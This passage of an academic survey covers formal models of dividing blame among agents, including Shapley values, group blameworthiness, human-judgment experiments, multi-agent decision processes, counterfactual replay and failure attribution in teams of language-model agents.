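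Efficiency seems harder to defend when any one person could have prevented the harm. Suppose ten people watch a stranger collapse. Each could call an ambulance without giving anything up, and each knows that nobody else will. Under the single-agent definition, each has a blameworthiness of 1. Every group of bystanders, including all ten together, also has a blameworthiness of 1, so the Shapley value gives each person 1/10. A lone bystander would have a blameworthiness of 1, and it is hard to see why nine other idle people should excuse him from most of it.

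The division thus increases blame where people needed each other, as Ana and Ben did, and reduces it where one person would have been enough. Readers who find this reduction unacceptable can still use each bystander's blame as a group of one, which remains 1.

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility does not always divide among individuals. Friedenberg and Halpern report that he compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient contributes a definite part of the flavour. They say he would apparently reject efficiency for such cases. At the gates, Ana could have achieved 0.1 alone, and the other 0.6 required both keepers. The Shapley value splits this 0.6 equally, but someone who agrees with Cooper could leave it with the pair. The definition of group blameworthiness does not require the division, and Friedenberg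 and Halpern call the two separable.

Under joint and several liability, Suzy could have to pay for the whole bottle. Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to explain this by saying that courts consider other things besides blameworthiness when they impose penalties than by saying that the law regards each defendant as fully to blame. The shares of blame could still matter when the defendant who paid tries to recover money from the others. If the flood did $700 of damage and Ana paid for all of it, shares of 0.4 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben would suggest that Ben owes her $300.

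This reading works well for the gates, where neither keeper alone could have been sure of preventing the flood. It seems less convincing for the bystanders, each of whom could have prevented all the harm. Still, the Shapley value has some support from legal scholarship. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez applied it in 2016 to cases where the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results agreed well with some case law. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition also leaves out how far each person departed from a legal norm, which courts may consider when several people cause a harm.

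### Beliefs, costs and the number of groups

The calculation for the gates used Ana's beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's epistemic state would be, and they allow either one member's beliefs or those that society thinks reasonable. The choice can affect whether the shares add up to the group's blame. Suppose Ben believed that Ana would open her gate with probability 0.1, just as she believed of him. By his beliefs, his share is 0.4 and hers is 0.3. If we judge each keeper by their own beliefs, both have 0.4. The total is then 0.8, although the pair's blame is only 0.7 by either set of beliefs.

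The committee example raises the same problem, because the group's blameworthiness ranges from 0.157 to 0.560 depending on whose beliefs we use. Using a single set of reasonable beliefs would give a single total to divide, but it would also mean judging people by beliefs they did not hold. This is easier to justify for a careless driver than for a fisherman who correctly predicted what everyone would do.

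The modeller supplies the cost of coordinating, because the causal model's equations for the gates do not describe how the keepers might reach an agreement. The pair's 0.7 therefore depends on the chosen cost of 3. Each extra unit of cost lowers the pair's figure by 0.1 and each keeper's share by 0.05. At a cost of 9, agreeing is no better than Ana opening her gate alone, and the shares are 0.1 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

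The division also depends on who could have started the coordination. The shares of 0.4 and 0.3 assume that both keepers were needed to start it. If Ana could have persuaded Ben by herself at a cost of 3, her figure alone would be 0.7, so her share would be 0.7 and his 0. If either could have persuaded the other, each would have a share of 0.35. In a dispute about blame, these facts may be harder to establish than anything about the gates, because people who have never tried to coordinate may have little idea what it would have cost.

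The number of groups grows quickly too. Each member of a seven-person committee belongs to 64 possible groups, and each of the hundred fishermen belongs to about 6 × 10²⁹. For each group, one also has to find the best epistemic state it could have brought about. This is manageable when the agents are alike, because then only the size of the group matters. Under member 1's beliefs, the other six committee members are interchangeable, so her result in the table above took only seven comparisons. For a hundred fishermen with different boats, debts and friends, one would have to estimate the average from a sample of orders.

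### How people divide blame

Friedenberg and Halpern planned to test whether people blame a group less when coordination seems difficult, and whether an agent's potential contribution affects her share of the blame. The experiments described here are relevant only to the second question. Participants judged individuals rather than whole groups, and the difficulty of coordinating did not vary, so the experiments test how people divide blame but not the formula for group blame.

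In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked whether blame depends on how teammates' contributions combine. In their first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two made starters, one made the main dish and one made dessert. To win, the team needed at least one good starter, a good main dish and a good dessert. The students rated each chef's blame for the team's loss on a seven-point scale.

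When all four chefs failed, the first starter chef received an average blame rating of 5.55. The rating fell to 4.46 when the other starter chef succeeded, which made the first one's dish unnecessary, and was 5.43 when the main dish succeeded instead. Splitting the blame equally among everyone who failed would give the same result in the last two cases, so people evidently considered the structure of the task. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility correctly predicts the fall, from 1/3 to 1/4, but it also predicts a rise to 1/2 when the main dish succeeds, and blame did not rise in that case.

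In a second experiment, 61 students in London rated players from 0 to 10 in a computer game with the same structure. The player in the first starter chef's position received 5.75 when everyone failed and 3.69 when the player who could have replaced her succeeded. Her rating rose significantly, to 6.95, only when both players whose success the team always needed had succeeded, so that her own failure decided the result.

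In both experiments, people blamed the players whose success was indispensable more than the two who could replace each other, even when all four had failed. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 for all of them. Zultan and colleagues suggested that people also consider how many ways there are for a player to become decisive. If there are several ways, requiring n₁, n₂ and so on changes, their model replaces the number of changes k in 1/(1 + k) with

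k = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

An experiment with 40 people recruited online tested this, using a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. D becomes decisive if C succeeds, which takes one change, or if A and B both succeed, which takes two. The model therefore gives D k = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and a responsibility of 0.6.

Shapley shares can also be worked out for this team. The ones below assume that every player who failed could have succeeded at no cost, and they use the actual results in place of anyone's earlier beliefs:

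| Situation | Player | Chockler and Halpern | Zultan and colleagues | Shapley share | Mean blame, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 13.00 |
| All fail | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 15.35 |
| All fail | D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 19.25 |
| Only B succeeds | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 12.08 |
| Only B succeeds | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 11.87 |
| Only B succeeds | D | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 19.08 |
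| Only C succeeds | A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 8.13 |

When all four fail, the Shapley shares rank the players in the same order as the ratings. They also predict that C receives less blame when B succeeds, a result that surprised Zultan and colleagues and contradicted all of their models. Once B has succeeded, A could have done the same for the team as C, so C was less necessary and C's share falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

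The sizes of the shares fit much less well. When C succeeds, neither A nor B could have helped, and A's share is 0, but people still gave A 8.13 out of 20. They seem to blame someone partly just for failing. The ratings also do not behave like parts of a fixed total, which is evidence against efficiency as a description of how people ordinarily judge. D's higher rating has another possible explanation. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* proposes that people also consider how critical someone's contribution appeared before anyone acted, and an experiment with 40 people supported this.

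Committee votes are a closer parallel to Friedenberg and Halpern's example. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed people votes by small political committees, along with the members' parties and the number of votes needed. In the first experiment, 40 people judged how important and how surprising one member's vote was in 27 scenarios. In the second, 208 people judged members' responsibility in 17 scenarios each, from a set of 170.

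The first experiment included two scenarios whose comparison is relevant to efficiency. In one, a policy needed all five votes and got them. In the other, it needed one vote and got exactly one. Every yes vote was decisive, so Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1 for each yes voter in both scenarios, while the Shapley value is 1/5 for each of the five voters and 1 for the single voter. People rated the single vote about 22 points more important than each of the five on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, each additional person who had voted for the outcome lowered a member's responsibility rating by about 6 points, after adjusting for how close the vote was to being decisive. People therefore seem to dilute responsibility, but by less than the Shapley value does.

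Langenhoff and colleagues also found that people held members more responsible for surprising votes, such as votes against their own party. They argue that a surprising vote reveals more about the person. But in the second experiment, adding surprise to a model with both causal factors raised its correlation with the average judgments only from 0.76 to 0.77. Surprise alone had a correlation of 0.29. In further experiments on morally charged policies, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of how wrong a vote was. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition has no term for what an act reveals about character.

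Experiments on effort challenge their cost term more directly. In 2023 Yang Xiang and others published experiments on a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's force is strength multiplied by effort, and they succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models of the human judgments of responsibility. The best one averages how little effort the contestant being judged made and how likely each contestant would have been to change the result by trying harder.

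For example, suppose that two contestants of strength 5 fail to lift a box of weight 5, one using 20% effort and the other 60%. The first needed at least 40% effort to make up the difference, and a higher level of effort picked at random would have reached that with probability 0.76. The second needed 80%, for which the probability is 0.53. The counterfactual part of the first contestant's blame is (0.76 + 1 − 0.53)/2, or about 0.62, and the second's is about 0.38. This is the Shapley formula for two agents, with 0.76 and 0.53 as their separate figures and 1 as the figure for the pair.

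The part based on actual effort is 0.8 for the first contestant and 0.4 for the second, so the combined predictions are about 0.71 and 0.39. Such predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.92 across the failures in the experiment and 0.90 across the successes. The combined model did better than either part alone.

Friedenberg and Halpern's definition would treat these two contestants alike if cost is proportional to effort. Each could have lifted the box by adding 20 percentage points of effort, and the definition counts only the extra cost of the alternative, so the second contestant gets no credit for having already tried harder. A modeller could reduce the problem by making each further unit of effort more costly than the last. But people gave similar blame to two contestants who made the same effort, even if one was stronger, which suggests that people care about effort in its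 own right. In a study with 360 participants (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*), people who had bonuses to hand out followed actual effort more closely than the combined model.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues also gave the box-lifting cases to three OpenAI language models released in 2024. The models' answers mostly followed force, so they gave similar answers for a strong contestant who barely tried and a weak one who tried hard. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.79 to 0.90 for successes, but at no more than 0.46 for failures. In *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues found the same reliance on force in ten models from three companies, and these models also differed from people mainly in judgments of failure.

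## Blame among agents who act many times, 2017 onwards

Suppose Ben sees whether Ana has opened her gate before he decides whether to open his. If she opens hers, he opens his with probability 0.6, and if she leaves it shut, he opens his with probability 0.2. Ana knows all this. Opening her gate would now cut the chance of a flood from 1 to 0.4, so her blameworthiness, ignoring effort, is 0.6 instead of 0.1. Ben's is 0, because her gate is already shut when he chooses and he can no longer prevent the flood.

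In Friedenberg and Halpern's model, each agent acts once. When agents act in sequence, an early act changes what the others later see and can still do, so part of its effect depends on their choices. In this version of the story, Ana's open gate is useless unless Ben follows her. The definitions below are meant to determine how much of such an effect to attribute to each agent. They hold each agent's strategy fixed. Ben's act may change when Ana's does, but the probabilities in his strategy stay at 0.6 and 0.2.

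### Team plans

The simplest sequences are plans in which everyone knows beforehand who will do what. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, showed how to turn such a plan into a causal model. A plan consists of tasks, an agent for each task, and an order. A task may have preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and doing it makes further things true or false. In their example of a road upgrade, one contractor must lay cables for traffic signals before another surfaces the road, because the cables go under the surface.

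For each task t, the model has yes-or-no variables for whether the task is possible, whether its agent intends to do it, and whether the agent does it. The main equations are:

- possible(t) = 1 if the agents have done the earlier tasks that t requires and nobody has since undone the results
- done(t) = possible(t) × intends(t)

Exogenous factors determine the intentions. If the plan fails, one looks for causes of the failure that consist of missing intentions, using Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. For each such cause, let k be the number of missing intentions in it plus the number of any variables held fixed, and let m be the number of those missing intentions that belong to a particular agent. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all such causes. This extends Chockler and Halpern's measure to agents who neglected more than one of their tasks.

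In a variant of the example, the second contractor must also finish a preparatory task before the first can lay the cables, and nobody does anything. If the first contractor was willing to lay the cables, the cause of the failure is the second contractor's neglect of his two tasks. His responsibility is 2/2 = 1 and the first contractor's is 0. If the first contractor was unwilling too, the cause has three members, and responsibility is 1/3 for the first contractor and 2/3 for the second.

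Nobody can observe which case is true, because the first contractor never had the chance to start. Alechina and colleagues therefore average over the possibilities, as expected responsibility does. If the first contractor was willing with probability 0.9, his expected responsibility is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. They also suggest presuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence to the contrary, which would reduce this to 0. The presumption seems fair, because it would be harsh to let doubt count against an agent when another agent's failure destroyed the evidence.

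Team plans are also easier to analyse than causal models in general, because fulfilling one more intention never makes a plan fail. A computer can therefore find a cause of a plan's failure in polynomial time, but computing the degree of responsibility is still NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. If there is only one way to bring about each task's preconditions, the failure has a single cause, made up of all the missing intentions, and the degree is also quick to compute.

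In these models, an agent's intention doesn't depend on what the other agents do. A contractor who neglects his work can make a colleague's task impossible, but he can't discourage the colleague from attempting it. If Ben is more likely to open his gate after seeing Ana open hers, representing his behaviour requires a model in which agents respond to what has happened.

### Markov decision processes

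A multi-agent Markov decision process has a set of possible states and, for each agent, a set of acts. At each step the agents observe the state and act. The state and the agents' acts determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that earlier states affect what happens next only through the current state. An agent's strategy gives a probability for each act in each state. The expected return J is the expected sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

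The gate example becomes a two-step process. Ana acts first, the next state records whether her gate is open, and Ben acts after seeing it. The final state records whether the valley has flooded.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, considered agents who share one return and fall short of the best they could have achieved. Let Δ be the shortfall, the difference between the highest possible J and the actual J. For a group S, let Δ_S be the amount by which its members could have raised J by choosing their best strategies while everyone else kept theirs. This resembles group blameworthiness, except that coordination is free and nobody's beliefs matter. They compared five rules for turning these amounts into blame for each agent:

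- The **Shapley value** averages what the agent adds over all orders of joining.
- The **Banzhaf index** averages what the agent adds over all groups of the other agents, giving each group the same weight.
- **Marginal contribution** is what the agent could have added alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group S more than Δ_S.
- **Average participation**, which is their own proposal, divides each Δ_S equally among those members of S who could make a difference to some group, and averages the results over all groups.

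The rules have the following properties:

| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame is at most Δ | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals Δ | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |
| Rationality: no group S gets more than Δ_S | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symmetry: equal contributors get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
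| Invariance: an agent who adds nothing to any group gets 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: adding more never lowers blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Performance monotonicity: a strategy that does at least as well never raises the agent's blame | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |

Contribution monotonicity is Friedenberg and Halpern's strong monotonicity axiom. Performance monotonicity is new and compares an agent's strategies while the other agents' strategies stay fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted it because a rule without it can blame agents more for doing better.

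They proved that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. The original gates, where neither keeper sees the other's choice, show why. Suppose that opening is free and that a flood costs the keepers 20 between them. If both leave their gates shut, efficiency and symmetry give each of them 10. If Ben instead opens his gate while Ana's stays shut, the valley still floods. The return is unchanged, so performance monotonicity, applied in both directions, keeps Ben's blame at 10. But Ben has now done all he can, and adding him to any group would not increase the loss it could have avoided, so invariance requires his blame to be 0.

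The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity. Suppose again that opening a gate costs 2. When both gates are shut, neither keeper could improve the return alone, but together they could raise it by 16, so each gets a blame of 8. If Ben opens his gate while Ana leaves hers shut, his blame falls to 1, even though his action lowers the return from −20 to −22. Marginal contribution, by contrast, gives him 2 for opening his gate and 0 for leaving it shut.

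Here I find the Shapley value more convincing, because Ben has done his part when he opens his gate. Blaming by marginal contribution would encourage each keeper to adapt to the other's neglect, and both gates would stay shut. Performance monotonicity is more attractive when no one can control what the other agents do.

In one test in the 2021 paper, two agents steer a single piece across a grid where some squares carry a penalty. The second agent can overrule the first but incurs a penalty for doing so, and it chooses its strategy using an estimate of how often the first will move well. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second agent the least blame when its estimate was correct. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so they would reward it for planning with a wrong estimate.

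In another test, four agents moved through a graph, and at each step at least m of them had to choose the lower level for the team to earn a reward instead of a penalty. All four always chose the upper level. The formulas give the following totals, as multiples of Δ, and the experiment showed the same pattern:

| Agents needed (m) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
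|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

When any one of the four agents could have prevented the shortfall, marginal contribution assigns each of them blame for all of it, so the total blame is four times the shortfall. It assigns no blame to anyone if two agents would have had to change together, which is the same problem that arose with the fishermen.

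These calculations assume that the agents' strategies are known, but in practice someone must estimate them from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that nobody should get more blame merely because an estimate is uncertain. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One cautious method that achieves it is to compute each agent's blame under every plausible set of strategies and take the lowest figure. In their tests, using the best estimate typically blamed an agent too much. The cautious method never did, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. For marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality, the total fell to 0 even when the possible errors were small.

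### Replaying a run with one act changed

The expected return is an average over many possible runs, but people usually want to assign blame for something that happened once. To work out what would have happened if one act in a recorded run had been different, we need a causal model of the process. In this model, each state and act is a function of its causes and a noise variable that represents the remaining randomness. We then apply abduction, action and prediction again. We use the recorded states and acts as evidence about the noise, change the one act, and compute the later states and acts with the noise unchanged.

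Suppose that Ana left her gate shut, Ben saw this and left his shut, and the valley flooded. To find out what would have happened if Ana had opened hers, we need to know how Ben would have responded on that particular evening. His strategy gives only the overall frequencies, and different mixtures of evenings can produce them:

| How Ben behaves that evening | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens whatever Ana does | 20% | 0% |
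| Opens only if Ana does | 40% | 60% |
| Opens only if Ana does not | 0% | 20% |
| Never opens | 40% | 20% |

In both models, Ben opens on 60% of the evenings when Ana does and on 20% of those when she does not. The recorded run rules out the first and third kinds of evening, which have a total probability of 20% in each model. The probability that Ben would have followed Ana is therefore 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in Model 1 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in Model 2. Ana's act made a larger difference in Model 2, although both models fit the records equally well.

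Neither more records nor an experiment that opened and shut Ana's gate at random would help, because on any one evening we see only one of Ben's two possible responses. The counterfactual is not identifiable, meaning that models with the same causal graph and the same observed frequencies can give different answers about it. Balke and Pearl's party-goer example illustrates this problem for a single choice. In a long run, it can arise at every random step, including steps that no agent controls, such as a patient's response to a drug.

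Replay therefore requires an assumption about the noise. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a class of models that excludes some odd counterfactual outcomes. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger assumption, noise monotonicity, which requires that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher noise value never leads to a lower value of the variable, whatever the circumstances. The paper proves that this assumption is enough to identify the counterfactuals it needs.

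Noise monotonicity rules out Model 2. In that model, on some evenings Ben opens only if Ana does, and on others only if she does not. Neither kind of evening can have the higher noise value, because Ana's choice determines which kind makes Ben more inclined to open. Model 1 satisfies the assumption, so the answer is 0.5.

The assumption is convenient, but it cannot be tested against records. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that for any multi-agent Markov decision process and any strategies, there is a noise-monotonic model that fits. They present this as an advantage, since the assumption does not restrict which processes one can study. It also means that someone accused based on a replay could not use any records to refute the assumption. Defending it would require knowledge of Ben himself, for example that he is sometimes tired but never contrary.

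### Which acts caused the outcome

If a model can replay a run, we can apply Halpern's definition of an actual cause to acts in a sequence. The 2022 paper argues that the results are sometimes wrong, because the definition ignores agents' reasons for acting as they did. The paper uses processes in which each agent sees only part of the state and has an information state, which summarises whatever the agent bases its decisions on.

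In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a man's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the man dies. If he had not poisoned it the first time, he would have done so the second time, and the man would still have died. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the first poisoning together with his doing nothing later. It is absurd to include his doing nothing, since he did nothing only because he had already poisoned the water.

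Halpern's 2015 definition handles this case correctly, by holding the second act fixed, but it has trouble with another. A bodyguard can put an antidote in a man's water or his wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the man dies. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the man survives, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of his death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so neither choice would have saved the man.

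Triantafyllou and colleagues begin with a minimal set of acts that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. They then divide these acts into the cause and the contingencies. An act is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed run. Otherwise it is a contingency, a further change that we have to suppose. In the first example, the earlier poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is a contingency. In the second, changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the man, so no larger set containing that act is minimal, and the bodyguard is cleared.

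The new definition also gives an odd result in the gate example. Suppose that Ben would have left his gate shut whatever Ana did. Preventing the flood then requires changing both acts. If Ana had opened her gate, Ben would have seen it open, so his information would have been different. His act is therefore a contingency, and Ana's shut gate is the whole cause. Ben bears no responsibility only because he could see Ana's gate; if he had been unable to see it, his act would have been part of the cause along with hers.

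This is reasonable as a view of causation, because Ben's only act was to leave his gate shut when opening it was pointless. His unwillingness to help is a part of his strategy that he never had occasion to act on. But anyone judging Ben would want to know about it.

The paper also changes the measure of responsibility. Under the older version for agents with several acts, the first assassin's responsibility is 1/2, because his second act must change too. It would have been 1 if he had planned only one attempt, so a more determined murderer gets less responsibility. The new measure does not count contingencies in the agent's own acts, so his responsibility is 1 in both cases. It also averages over all the causes involving the agent, with weights that the user chooses, whereas the older measure uses only the cause that gives the highest responsibility.

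To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game for two teams of two. In each round a prize card turns up, every player bids a card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they examined 50 games that one team failed to win. With six cards, the two players on that team make a total of 12 plays. In at least half of the six-card games, Halpern's definition counted two or more plays as parts of causes when the player would have had different information. Most of these games had 13 or more causes, of which at least four failed the minimality test that clears the bodyguard.

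Correcting these faults changed the two players' responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the measure, the largest changes in any game. The faults violate conditions that the paper itself proposes, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right. The search for causes was exhaustive and considered at most four acts at a time. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising combinations first.

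### Effects that pass through other agents

Replaying a run may show that an act made a large difference without showing how. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can accept or override each one. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient gets worse. In a replay where the AI recommends treatment E instead, the patient survives. But E may be no better than C. The clinician might have disliked E so much that she overrode it with another treatment, which worked.

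*Agent-Specific Effects* defines the part of the difference that comes through the clinician by comparing three versions of the run:

1. The AI recommends E, and the clinician responds as she naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did, and everything happens as recorded.
3. The AI does everything it did in the second version, while the clinician does everything she did in the first.

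The clinician-specific effect is the probability of a good outcome in the third version minus that in the second. An earlier method, path-specific effects, deactivates chosen arrows in the causal graph and compares only two versions. It can give wrong results when decisions span several steps. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and overrides only when the patient is in a critical condition. A different first treatment could still change her later decisions by changing the patient's condition. Deactivating the arrow from the treatment to the patient's next state removes that influence, so the calculated effect through her is zero.

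Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated patient, with eight possible treatments and up to 20 rounds. From runs in which treatment failed, they collected 9,197 alternative acts that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even when they set the clinician's trust in the AI fairly high, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A replay that measured only the total effect would have attributed the effect of the clinician's response to the AI's recommendation. Because the clinician was also a program, the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

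They checked the method's robustness in a separate simulation, where six agents moved through a graph and the true causal model was known. Small errors in the estimated strategies had little effect. Assuming the wrong ordering of the moves up, down and straight could distort the results badly, although reversing the correct ordering mattered much less.

A natural next step is to divide the total effect of an act between the agents who respond to it and the state of the world. Measuring each part separately and adding them up fails because the sum can differ from the total effect. In Model 1, Ana's opening her gate would have raised the probability of a dry valley by 0.5. But the valley floods if her gate stays shut and Ben acts as though it were open, and it also floods if her gate is open and Ben acts as he actually did. Each part measured separately is therefore 0, although the total effect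 is 0.5.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved a formula whose parts do add up:

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse effect through the state

The reverse effect is the difference made by starting from the run with the changed act and undoing the act's influence on the state, while the agents still respond as if it had happened. In the gates example, shutting Ana's gate again while keeping Ben's responses the same lowers the probability of a dry valley from 0.5 to 0. The reverse effect is therefore −0.5, and the total is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

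By this formula, Ben's response contributes nothing and the state contributes everything, even though Ana's open gate would have been useless without him. If we changed the state first and Ben's response second, the whole 0.5 would go to Ben's response instead. The contributions add up to the total in either order, but when two things have an effect only in combination, the order determines which of them gets the credit. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over orders. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it to divide the agents' part among the agents, but not to divide the total between the agents and the state.

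In the main example, the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. The treatment would then have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes through the later acts of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. The method divides the 0.446 among the patient's successive states, according to how much the random factors at each state contribute to the uncertainty about the effect.

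### Failures in teams of language models

Developers now build teams of language-model agents that plan, write code and check one another's work. When a team fails, the developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems, some designed by people and some generated by algorithms. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures. Each annotation names the agent responsible and the step of the decisive error, with a written explanation.

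An attribution method that uses only the log has to guess these labels. The step is harder to guess than the agent because a log usually has many more steps than agents. With four agents and fifty steps, a random guess would be right 25% of the time for the agent and 2% of the time for the step, so we can't infer much about a method's accuracy on one from its accuracy on the other.

*ReCast* (2026) formally defines a decisive error. Step t is a decisive error if the task succeeds when the act at t is replaced with a feasible correct one and the system is run again from there, with everything before t unchanged. The earliest such step is the root cause, and the agent who acted at that step is the one to fix. The method itself ranks the steps of a recorded run using learned representations, without carrying out the intervention in the definition.

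This is a but-for test on single acts, and it has that test's weaknesses. If two agents make separate mistakes and either would have ruined the task, correcting only one does not save it. Neither error is then decisive, just as neither keeper's shut gate was a but-for cause of the flood. The rule about the earliest step creates a different problem. Suppose a programmer introduces a bug and a reviewer, whose only job is to catch bugs, misses it. Correcting either act would have saved the task, so both agents have a responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under this definition, however, only the programmer's error is decisive, because it came first.

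Several newer methods carry out the intervention. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes one that prompts a language model for small corrections to a step and reruns everything after that step. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success. This score doesn't account for chance, and language-model agents often behave differently when run twice. Suppose that a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if rerun from the same point without any correction. Five useless corrections would then produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, so a harmless step would usually score 1.

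A fairer test compares success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action for the chosen step from the agent's own strategy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses the Shapley value for steps that interact, which should help with pairs of mistakes. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, ReplayRCA, which restores the run to the chosen point and compares the changed action with a placebo, a rerun that repeats the original action. With this comparison, a correction in the example above would have to succeed clearly more than 20% of the time.

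Other methods differ mainly in what they change. DoVer edits messages or plans to test a suspicion formed by reading the log. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes two more methods. ErrorProbe works backwards from a visible symptom and checks the suspected steps by running tools or the environment. C3 holds the history fixed up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent, and compares what follows.

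Rerunning a system with fresh randomness estimates what usually happens from a given point on, whereas the counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one particular occasion. If we could repeat the evening from the moment Ana opens her gate, Ben would open his 60% of the time. On the evening that actually occurred, the probability that he would have opened it was 50% or 75%, depending on the model. Reruns therefore avoid the untestable assumption about noise. A developer who wants to improve the system probably needs the rerun estimate, while someone judging one particular failure needs the counterfactual. Nobody can record and replay Ben's moods, but a developer can record a program's random numbers and reuse them, so both may be possible with software.

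The labels are also a problem, because an annotator may be wrong about which step was decisive. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the stricter view that attributing a failure requires a counterfactual somebody has actually run. Liu, Xi and colleagues built the 2026 dataset Who&When Pro by replaying the first part of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the faulty step is known from the start. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make by themselves.

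Every method that reruns part of a log must also restore the environment, including files, accounts and web pages that the agents may have changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examines this for archived failures of coding agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It treats the accuracy of the restored environment separately from the accuracy of the attribution. A restored run can look the same to the agent but differ in some hidden state, so a correction that succeeds there might have failed in the original run.

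## Causal games, 2023: interventions to which other agents respond

The replays above hold Ben's strategy fixed, which is reasonable if Ana acts without warning. But if she had promised a week earlier to open her gate, Ben could have changed his strategy to always following her.

This can matter a great deal in the original gates example, where neither keeper sees the other's choice. Suppose both keepers mean to leave their gates shut. If a stranger opens Ana's gate without telling anyone, Ben still leaves his shut and the valley floods. If Ben learns beforehand that Ana's gate will be open, opening his own lowers his payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 10, so he opens it and the valley stays dry. The equation B = U_B covers only the first case, because it makes Ben's choice independent of anything Ana announces.

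Hammond and colleagues developed causal games to cover both cases. They list blame and intention among possible applications, because one agent's known plan may leave another agent with no rational response except a harmful one.

### Building a causal game

A causal game starts as a graph whose variables are decisions, payoffs and chance variables, such as the worker's temperament in the job-market example. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. The worker observes temperament but the firm doesn't, so an arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision about university but not to the firm's decision about hiring.

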